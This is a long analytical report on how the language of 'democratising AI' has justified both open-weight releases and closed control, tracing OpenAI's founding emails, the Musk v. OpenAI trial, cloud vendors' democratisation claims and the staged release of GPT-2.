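# How appeals to democracy have justified both open releases and concentrated control of AI

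## What "democratising AI" means, and how to tell whether the argument decided anything

Since the mid-2010s, companies, governments and campaigners have argued over who should build artificial intelligence, who may use it and who gets to decide, many of them in the name of democracy. Developers have used the word "democratic" both for publishing models that anyone can download and change and for selling access to models kept on their own servers. Governments have used the same language to justify funding national AI programmes and keeping a few domestic companies ahead of foreign rivals.

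By 2026 nearly everyone with a stake in AI was appealing to freedom or the public good. OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and the governments of the United States and China all did so while backing incompatible policies. This is partly because "democratising" means different things to different speakers. Separating those meanings removes a fair amount of the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't show whether the people who gave a democratic reason were acting on it.

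Much of the quarrel is about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Companies often call such models open-source, but strictly, an open-source model comes with everything people need to study, modify and share it, and the makers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and some of the code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and returns the answers. Some arrangements fall in between, such as gated access, where the developer or a government approves each user. Published weights normally come with a licence, whose legal terms may forbid certain uses. A licence is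 hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the weights, whereas the operator of an API can close an account.

### Four senses, and one release

Most later writers on the subject start from *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which found four meanings in how AI companies were using the phrase.

Democratising *use* means making AI easy for many people to use. Microsoft meant this when it promised "to take it from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have meant it too when he said he wanted a future where "access to AI is super democratized" (quoted in Groves 2023, *Going public*). Democratising *development* means letting more people build and alter the systems. Stability AI gave this reason for letting people download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that nobody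 outside Vietnam knows what is best for people there. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* uses the broader term "benefits" instead of "profits". Democratising *governance* means giving more people a say over whether, how and by whom AI gets built, shared and used.

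Speakers switch between these four meanings without noticing, or without saying so. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted the benefits of, access to, and governance of artificial general intelligence to be "widely and fairly shared", which combines three of the four in one sentence.

Sliding between senses of "democratising AI" matters because the senses can conflict. Suppose a company has trained a model that designs drugs. Seger and colleagues use drug discovery as an example of a tool that few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would benefit from using directly, and that someone could easily use to find new toxins. The company can publish the weights, sell access through an API, or limit access to approved laboratories.

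Publishing the model is plainly best for democratising development, because a university in Nairobi could retrain it on a local disease without asking permission. It is less clearly best for use, because many clinics don't own the hardware to run the model, and a cheap API might reach more of them. The effect on sharing profits is even less clear. By publishing, the company gives up revenue that it might have shared, though nothing would have obliged it to share any.

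If organisers also convened a citizens' assembly, they would pick residents by lot, let them question experts, and ask them what should happen to the model. The assembly might want only approved laboratories to have access. If the company published the model anyway, development would become more democratic but governance less so. If it obeyed, the university would have to apply for access and wait. The public might still get most of what it cares about, since medicines can reach people who never use the model.

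Seger and colleagues think governance should take priority in such conflicts. They argue that spreading a technology is good only if the people it affects would accept that, so the other three senses depend on the governance sense for their moral value. They suggest that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say something like "broad accessibility". They apply the point to Mostaque, who had warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". He was defending the release of models as a way to distribute control, but this left open who should make a decision as large as the release itself, and in practice one company made it.

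A supporter of open weights doesn't have to accept this ranking. Liberal democracies protect some freedoms from majority vote, including the freedom to publish, and one can argue that sharing a model deserves the same protection. Keeping a model closed is also a decision that one company makes for everybody. But a company can open a closed model later, while nobody can recall published weights, so publishing takes an option away from any later assembly. Closing a model may also fail, because others may reproduce what a company withholds. In 2022 Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones a visual style, citing the danger of misuse. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced it on Stable Diffusion in 11 days and released the result.

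### Democratic by address

In a fifth sense, which the four leave out, "democratic AI" means AI that democratic countries build or lead, whoever controls it within those countries. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann criticises this claim in *How to really democratize AI*. She writes that large technology firms call themselves aligned with democratic values because they operate on democratic territory, and that many people think it justified to let those firms decide alone, on the grounds that only they can win an "arms race" against undemocratic competitors.

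This sense has a better case than that description suggests. A company in a democracy faces courts, a press and legislators whom voters can remove, and a company under an authoritarian government mostly doesn't. If one of the two is going to hold the strongest systems, it is reasonable to care which. But the argument is about relations between states, and it gives citizens of the leading democracy no new say over AI. It can also be used to justify the opposite of all four other senses at once: fewer developers, closed weights, larger profits for the leading companies and less time for consultation.

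The fifth sense looks different outside the leading countries. A contribution published by the AI Now Institute argues that a country has only "distributed the terminals" of somebody else's authority if it acquires its own servers but runs models whose governance still follows the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing. This is an argument for sovereign AI, meaning models or computing capacity that a state controls or can rely on without foreign permission, and it is also called democratisation.

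### What researchers mean by it

Companies have an obvious interest in using a flattering word like "democratising", but researchers might use it more carefully. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*. They searched natural language processing and machine learning papers from four leading publication venues, up to November 2023, for every sentence containing "democra". After removing organisation names, sample data and other accidental matches, first automatically and then by hand, they had 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

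Two of them sorted the excerpts by theme. "Democratisation" was by far the most common, with 213 papers. Another 67 discussed things democracy needs, 58 discussed dangers to it, and 35 used "democratic" in a mathematical sense, such as for a system in which each component gets one vote. The papers that mentioned democracy in other ways tended to bring up debate, deliberation and diversity, while those on democratisation brought up access, ease of use and lower costs. One pursued "an ambitious goal of democratizing the cost of pretraining", the first and most expensive stage of making a model.

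Of those 213 papers, 59% did not explain what would do the democratising, and 75% named no goal for it. When authors named a cause, it was usually a saving in computing power, time or money.

The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on the themes. On the finer labels, which support the contrast between access and deliberation, their agreement score was 0.349, conventionally rated only fair. The team defends this score by noting that agreeing by chance is much harder with 110 possible labels. A single annotator coded the causes and goals. However, none of the 30 papers read closely considered what it was democratising or planned how to do it, so the main result probably stands. The evidence stops in 2023 and covers research papers, which are a different kind of writing from company announcements and government strategies.

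Subramonian and colleagues advise researchers to say "access" when they mean access. They also found that researchers use "democratic" for random selection, consensus and majority voting, although a system can't use all three at once. The governance sense of the word is therefore ambiguous too. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about a version in which democracy means discovering the good values that the majority supposedly already holds, then bringing ideological minorities into line.

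If "democratising" mostly means giving people access, the terms of that access matter. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) calls the democratisation of AI an economic agenda in which users lease access to large systems and the owner keeps control. This describes APIs well but open weights less well, because people can keep running a downloaded copy even if its maker later changes course. Rehak answers that these users still lack the data, money and machines to build the next model.

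### Whether anyone should democratise AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (published online in 2022 and in print in 2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to the most popular form of the governance sense, which asks for more people to take part in more decisions about AI.

The first objection is about when people are owed a democratic justification. Himmelreich holds that they are owed one when something coerces them, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation with others. States do all of these things. An AI system does none of them on its own, though the police force or tax office using it does. The next objection is that democratising AI is redundant, because a police force already answers to elected government, and legislatures can set the broad rules and leave detailed choices, such as which data to train on, to experts and firms. Participation also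 takes time, money and connections, and the people with the least of these will take part least, so more participation can deepen the injustice it was supposed to cure. Another objection is that the public can overlook things that matter morally. Finally, participation is the wrong remedy for the cases that usually motivate the demand for it, such as a hiring tool that discriminates, since a vote needn't make the tool any fairer.

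Himmelreich proposes improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government. The article concludes by acknowledging that the question is less whether to democratise AI than how to do it.

The best reply I know of is unavailable in slogans and takes a concrete law as its example.

 

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, imagine a statute that permits only those text and image generators that watermark their output. Voters would have decided something about watermarks, but not whether firms may replace their translators with such a system, even though the statute allows it. Laws leave many choices of this size for somebody else to make. Wielinga and Buijsman use the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea that people suffer domination when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no comparable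 power in return. They accept that in principle nobody needs a further vote where a law specifically allows or forbids something. Where it does neither, they argue, affected people need a voice that decision-makers take seriously. They also think AI may sometimes have pervasive effects by itself, because search engines and social media feeds could not exist without their algorithms.

This seems right about redundancy, and it applies directly to releases because the law has mostly let developers decide whether to publish weights. They concede more on cost. They suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern systems more than design them, but admit that some people won't be able to take part and will need others to look after their interests.

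Wielinga and Buijsman's evidence that having a voice matters whatever the result is suggestive at best. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people judged an algorithm's division of goods fairer once they could discuss and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Being heard may have made the difference, but Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may just have learned that the division was already as good as it could be.

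The strength of the objections depends on what democracy means. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that Himmelreich mainly has in mind elections and the adding up of votes. A panel that deliberates before it decides escapes some of the criticism, though it still costs money and a company may still ignore it. Zimmermann bluntly answers the broader worry that democracies decide badly by saying that they do and that corporate boards are worse, but asserts this more than demonstrates it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, treat eight common sceptical arguments as traps. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, maintain that democratising AI effectively requires democratic governance. The objections don't apply to democratising AI's use, development or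 profits, so neither Himmelreich's criticism nor the replies to it bear on a company's decision to publish its weights to help outside developers.

### Telling a reason from a justification

Go back to the drug-design company, and suppose that it publishes the weights and its chief executive announces that such power should belong to everyone. That may be a good argument. Whether it is why the company published is a separate matter, and four questions help with it:

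1. Did anyone state the reason privately before the decision?
2. Did the reason survive when the speaker's interest changed?
3. Did acting on it cost anything?
4. Would the decision have differed without it?

The fourth question matters most, but nobody can observe the answer because the company decides only once. The other three help answer it indirectly. Private messages from before the decision are useful because the people writing them had less of an audience to please. A change in the company's interests helps separate motives that used to favour the same choice. If a company praises openness while it trails its competitors and stops when it leads, that suggests the praise depended on its competitive position. If it turned down a lucrative exclusive contract in order to publish, that is hard to explain unless somebody there believed the democratic argument.

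A reason is *deciding* if the decision would probably have been different without it. It is *supporting* if people sincerely held it and it shaped how they carried out the decision, but it did not settle what they decided. For example, concern for poor countries would be a supporting reason if the drug company published to undercut a rival, and scientists who cared about those countries persuaded it to add a small version that runs on cheap machines. A reason is *legitimation* if people offered it to make a decision acceptable to others when something else had settled the matter. Helping the public would be legitimation if the messages discussed only the rival and only the press release mentioned the public.

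Legitimation is close to what Lin calls "democracy washing", but either can occur without the other. Lin objects that a vague label stops people from examining how a practice affects the distribution of power. Speakers can have this effect even when they are sincere, and they can also give insincere reasons that are precise.

The test may not be able to separate principle from profit when both lead to the same choice, and one organisation can have both motives. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post on the blog Programmable Mutter, rejects the view that talk of democratic AI is all window-dressing. It argues that many people at the workshops deeply believe in the idea, while the profit model helps to explain why companies carry out so little of it. A change of position can also have an innocent explanation. Seger and colleagues expect the harm from misuse to grow as models improve,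 so a developer who favoured publishing weak models and opposes publishing strong ones may be applying the same principle to new facts.

The written record is also selective and incomplete. Litigants choose which emails to put before a court, leakers have their own purposes, and much of what settles a decision is said in conversation. Disclosure also varies by country. An American company may have to hand over its messages in a lawsuit, but a Chinese ministry will not, so asking the same four questions of both will reveal more hypocrisy in the company than in the ministry. Where little evidence has come out, the matter remains open.

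Showing that an argument served as legitimation also doesn't refute it. Even if the drug company published the model only to hurt its rival, the university in Nairobi still has it and may have gained the independence that the press release promised. We would have to look at what the university managed to do with the weights to find out.

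## OpenAI's promise of openness and its founders' private emails, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI is an unusually good case for comparing a democratic promise with the reasons behind it, because its founders fell out and their emails became public. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company. Greg Brockman, former technology chief of the payments firm Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher who had just left Google, wrote the announcement. They wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and, out of love of liberty, to be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. They would strongly encourage their researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. They and other backers had committed $1 billion.

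OpenAI's 2015 announcement originally said that its founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page now lacks the word "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the original wording on the day of the announcement for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. It also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day. The founders therefore never promised to spread everything, though anyone reading the current page could think they had.

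OpenAI made a firmer promise to the Internal Revenue Service. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI called sharing research with the public "central to the mission" in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status. It also said that it would share software under open-source licences, had no plans to develop commercial products, and would keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

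### Drafting the promise

OpenAI published some of the founders' emails in its defence, and others became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents them in date order. The emails are a partial record, since the founders also decided things by phone and in meetings.

In the first email, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which the technology "belongs to the world" through some sort of non-profit and the staff get start-up-like pay if the project works.

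A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use it for the good of the world and decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. They would also keep discussing which work to open-source. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

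So Altman was thinking about distribution six months before he had an audience for it. But he proposed to distribute the benefits of AI and leave the decisions to five rich men, which did nothing to democratise governance. Openness was also conditional from the beginning. In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

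Brockman told Musk on 22 November that the announcement mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to those the founders wanted to hire. He hoped to shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company, and thought this was the best way to become a leading institution. Musk also wanted the public to root for them. He thought the planned $100 million in funding would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't.

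On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs with the comment "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Musk's draft said that spreading AI widely would ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". In his own version, Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The text published three days later contained neither phrase. The founders had replaced a statement against concentration, which would have applied to OpenAI as much as to Google, with one that favoured distributing AI as widely as safety allowed and left OpenAI to judge what was safe.

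### The fast-takeoff argument

The first serious private objection to openness came three weeks after the launch. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published copy emailed Musk about interviews in which he and Altman had praised open-source AI. The writer warned that open-sourcing was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex that asked whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour with a summary of the post's argument.

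The argument concerns a hard or fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody else has time to react. Sutskever put it in one sentence. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. At some point an AI may become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one faster.
2. Whoever gets there first then leaves everyone else behind, and has little time to correct mistakes.
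3. Building a system that is safe as well as powerful takes more work than building one that is merely powerful. Given the same knowledge, a careless builder finishes sooner.
4. If the leading laboratories publish everything, everybody has the same knowledge. The race then depends on who has the most hardware and who is willing to skip the safety work.
5. Openness therefore raises the chance that the winner is an unscrupulous group with plenty of computers. A careful laboratory that kept its methods to itself could have used its head start on safety.

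Sutskever accepted the conclusion for the future. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

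If AI improves gradually, rivals can catch up, and distributing it widely looks more like a safeguard. Brockman made that case in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact checker at *Wired*. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might not immediately share a dangerous technology. Musk approved the answers, so by then the founders were at least prepared to tell a journalist about this reservation.

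How much publishing matters also depends on what the unscrupulous group lacks. In February 2016 Sutskever thought the field was missing key ideas and that computing power came second. If that was right, publishing the ideas would give away the most valuable thing. By mid-2017 he thought hardware was the limit. If so, published ideas would do little for a group without computers but would greatly help one that had them, which in practice meant Google.

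Step 5 has a weakness that neither Sutskever nor Musk mentioned. It assumes that the laboratory keeping the secrets is the careful one, which nobody outside could check. A secretive laboratory with a lead is also the most likely to gain the monopoly the founders had set out to prevent.

Sutskever seems to have believed in the scenario. In July 2017 he told Musk that within about four years an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". OpenAI later defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified in 2026 that in early 2018 the staff didn't know whether a system that became superintelligent overnight was science fiction. The quotation comes from *Live updates*, the running courtroom reports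 of the Californian television station KTVU.

OpenAI later used the exchange against Musk. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes Sutskever's email to show that Musk understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email supports that claim, but the quotation ends in an ellipsis just before the parenthesis about recruitment. The main text therefore omits the founders' practical reason for being open at first and gives only their principled reason for becoming less open later.

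### Who would control it

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money. In June Sutskever told Musk that university labs had once been able to compete with Google because a big computer cluster only let Google run more experiments. Now, he said, researchers could combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment, and the smallest cluster worth having was 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he estimated that someone could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wrote that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. With the money, he wrote, OpenAI would have a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created.

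This is very different from many agents of about equal strength keeping one another in check. Sutskever may have thought a benevolent leader was the only alternative to Google, but exclusive control of the best chips would concentrate the means of building AI even if the leader shared the benefits widely.

Musk and the others discussed a for-profit company that could raise the money, then argued over who would run it. According to notes that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis sent him on 28 August, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four members and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected his influence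 to fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16.

A week later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they had seen in the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so badly or how AGI connected to his political goals.

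Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

The two sides have since told this story differently. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, maintained that it had refused because one man's control would be contrary to the mission. Its summary quotes Musk's phrase about initial control without the words "but this will change quickly", though the whole email is printed underneath. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk told the jury that his majority stake was meant to shrink quickly as investors joined, and that the others really wanted as much of the ownership as possible for themselves.

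Musk has some evidence for this. KTVU reported that his lawyer read to the court from Brockman's private journal of August 2017, in which Brockman called the moment their only chance to "get out from Elon" and noted that it could make him a billion dollars. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. But they were apologising for having neglected control because of the money, and they would have had little reason to confess that if they only wanted larger stakes. They had also nearly accepted Musk's terms, and wrote that they would gladly give up equity and personal control to work with him.

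### Publishing less

OpenAI's 2018 Charter can be read as a settlement of these arguments. In it, the company committed to avoiding uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", but it made no commitment about who would own or govern the company. OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards.

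Sutskever had made essentially the same point about publishing when he wrote to Musk more than two years earlier, so OpenAI did not invent the safety reason to cover a commercial decision. OpenAI first had to act on the policy in 2019, with the text generator GPT-2.

OpenAI's other public statements also moved away from promising to share its technology. An undated page from about 2017, OpenAI's *Mission*, promised to spread "AGI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, whereas the launch announcement had spoken of spreading AI. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions of its purpose that OpenAI files with its tax returns. The 2016 description said OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but OpenAI deleted that sentence in 2018.

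By then there was also a competitive argument against openness. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had gone to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and couldn't seriously compete with Google. He wrote that continuing to do research in the open might make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right, and left the board in February.

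On the same day as Karpathy's email, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit and be perceived as providing a public good to researchers. In the same email he wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". The launch announcement had said researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish, though it counted blog posts and code as well as papers. OpenAI did publish useful work, and DeepMind was using one of its published algorithms in 2017, but within little more than two years of the launch papers had stopped being a priority.

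In 2018 the safety reason and the competitive reason supported the same course, and the emails don't show which one determined the wording of the Charter. The safety reason was older. The competitive one came from outside the company but fit OpenAI's circumstances better, because the people involved thought it was losing to Google and did not think it was about to build AGI.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In February 2023 Musk tweeted that OpenAI "was created as an open source" non-profit to counter Google, which was why he had named it "Open" AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. He sued a year later. According to Metz (2024), he alleged that the company's closeness to Microsoft, its largest investor, had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology. The main claims at trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. As part of the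 alleged breach, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI gave up its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk's own conduct weakened the claim. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the "Yup" email, then asked whether his company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. He answered "No, but it will", according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*. Brockman testified that Musk had planned to develop AI at Tesla after leaving, and to keep it secret because shareholders wouldn't like it.

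OpenAI's evidence had problems too. KTVU reported that Brockman, asked whether OpenAI open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, said "No". That is hard to reconcile with the algorithm that DeepMind borrowed, or with the application to the tax authorities, unless he meant something narrower than the report conveys. The station also reported that OpenAI said it removed "open source" from its founding certificate in 2022 because openness would speed up its competitors. OpenAI was ahead by then, and its stated reason for closing was similar to Karpathy's.

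The court never examined the fast-takeoff argument. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the parties to keep AI's dangers to humanity out of the case, which she said was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

On 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public, the verdict indicated that the jurors thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before suing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had made him a promise or broken one. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

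### Google, recruits and the public

Fear of a Google monopoly was clearly a deciding reason for founding OpenAI, since without Google there would have been no particular reason to start a laboratory in 2015. Altman's first email, written before the project had a name, starts from that fear, and Musk was still writing mainly about it in 2018. It persisted through every change of plan, and because of it the founders were willing to give up the non-profit structure and Musk was willing to give up OpenAI.

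Preventing a Google monopoly is a democratic aim only if nobody else gets the monopoly, though, and by mid-2017 Sutskever was planning for OpenAI to have an overwhelming advantage. Fear of a Google monopoly also doesn't explain why OpenAI published its work. At first OpenAI could be open while competing with Google because it had little to lose, but once that changed, the same rivalry became an argument for secrecy.

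Recruitment is the most likely deciding reason for OpenAI's early openness. Sutskever names no other benefit of sharing in his email of January 2016, and by Musk's own account the launch announcement was largely a recruiting advertisement. Good researchers also expected to publish, and a new laboratory that refused would have struggled to hire from Google. According to figures that Karpathy passed on to Musk in early 2018, Google had submitted 83 papers to one leading conference, far more than anyone else. So OpenAI gave up little by being open in these years, and its openness was less distinctive than the announcement suggested.

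The researchers who joined OpenAI may have believed in its mission more than the managers who used it to recruit them. On launch day Altman passed on a remark from the new staff that DeepMind, which was preparing counter-offers, didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. According to Brockman's figures from February 2016, the founding researchers had salaries of $275,000 plus a share in Y Combinator's investments, while one of them had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. They had agreed to join for less, but OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. Any who accepted less money because they believed in the mission were still acting on it, whatever their managers' reasons for advertising it.

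Altman and Musk both appealed to democratic distribution in private, and it probably influenced the choice of a non-profit, so it was a supporting reason for founding OpenAI. It looks more like a public justification for publishing research than a motive. The founders told the public that AI should be widely distributed, but when someone challenged them on open-sourcing, Sutskever told the others that the promise was to share AI's benefits, and that the reason to share the science was to attract staff.

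The strongest evidence that OpenAI's other founders sincerely opposed concentrated control is that they refused Musk's terms in 2017. They put their objection in writing to Musk, who was funding much of the project, and lost his money. But refusing also served their own interests, because they would have more power and larger stakes in a company he didn't control. They might have made the same decision without the principle.

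OpenAI still needed billions of dollars. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on an arrangement in which four or five large corporations would invest for a return capped at 50 times their money. She wrote that they seemed willing to do so "just for access reasons".

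## Cloud access as democratisation, and OpenAI's move to paid access, 2016 to 2021

Microsoft, which later paid for access to OpenAI, had been promising to democratise AI since 2016. That September its chief executive, Satya Nadella (2016), told a company conference that the printing press had raised the number of books in the world from about 30,000 to 12 million in fifty years. He said technology had democratised information and should now do the same for intelligence.

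*Democratizing AI*, the campaign's web page, described how Microsoft would put AI into assistants such as Cortana and into all its applications, and sell developers the same abilities as APIs. The company would also build what it called the world's most powerful AI supercomputer and open it to anyone through the cloud. This widened use, since a small firm could rent by the hour chips that it could never have bought. But unlike the buyer of a printed book, a cloud customer has access only while the customer keeps paying and Microsoft chooses to offer the service.

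Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (November 2016) announced a partnership with OpenAI, which would use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as its main computing platform. Microsoft said the two shared an ambition to democratise AI. Its interest appears more commercial in the private documents from Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of these, many of them exhibits that his side chose. In slides from August 2016, Microsoft valued OpenAI for its "halo effect" on Azure's new chips and for the new developers it would attract. Nadella had been interested since the day after OpenAI's launch, when he saw Amazon among the donors and wondered how OpenAI could stay truly "open" if it was tied only to Amazon's cloud.

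### Free software and paid computers

Google took up the slogan in March 2017, when Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently become chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, told its customers that democratisation must be the next step for AI. Petersen (2017), in *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI*, noted that the heads of Salesforce and Microsoft were already saying much the same. Li (2017), in *Welcome Kaggle to Google Cloud*, described democratisation as lowering the barriers to entry for developers, users and enterprises.

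Google had already released TensorFlow, a software toolkit for building and training machine-learning models, in 2015. Anyone can run it on any computer without paying Google, but it can still bring Google customers.

Students and engineers learn TensorFlow because it is free and good, and their programs come to depend on it. By 2017 the University of Toronto taught it in its introductory machine-learning course (MIT Technology Review, *Google Stakes Its Future on a Piece of Software*, 2017). Some of these people eventually want to train a model too large for their own machines, so they rent many specialised chips for a short time. Any cloud company can supply the chips, but Google made its own cloud the easiest place to run TensorFlow programs. *Announcing Google Cloud Video Intelligence API, and more Cloud Machine Learning updates* (Li, 2017) announced the general release of a paid service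 for training TensorFlow models. Google also designed its own chips for TensorFlow, which Mytton, in *Google's cloud strategy becomes clearer with TensorFlow*, thought competitors would find especially hard to replicate.

Google needed cloud customers because it was a distant third behind Amazon and Microsoft in a market that MIT Technology Review put at roughly $40 billion. It had also already had to adapt to a standard set by others. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Rajat Monga, one of TensorFlow's engineering leaders, said Google considered its database system Bigtable better than HBase, an open alternative, but customers were used to HBase, so Google's cloud had to offer HBase's interface as well. Publishing TensorFlow early gave Google a chance to make its own design the one that people were used to.

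Giving people a toolkit that they can keep and modify still democratises development. Users could take TensorFlow to a competitor's cloud, and Microsoft advertised that Azure supported it. Companies that did not sell cloud services could also gain from releasing free tools. Facebook released a rival toolkit, PyTorch, in 2016, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has talked about the improvements that outside developers contributed to PyTorch, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024).

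But the cloud firms also used "democratising" for paid services, which gave customers much less than releasing the tools did. In early 2018 Google's *Cloud AutoML* presented a drag-and-drop service for training image-recognition models as part of its "mission to democratize AI". More than 10,000 businesses were using Google's AI services by then. Customers who trained a model with the new service ran it on Google's cloud.

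### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a model when it had no product to sell. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for several paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

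OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It cited the passage in its Charter about publishing less for safety reasons, called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. It accepted that some researchers could rebuild the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

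OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

| Date | Largest public version | What OpenAI said then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Full model too risky to publish yet |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many others could train a similar model |
| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

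(OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.)

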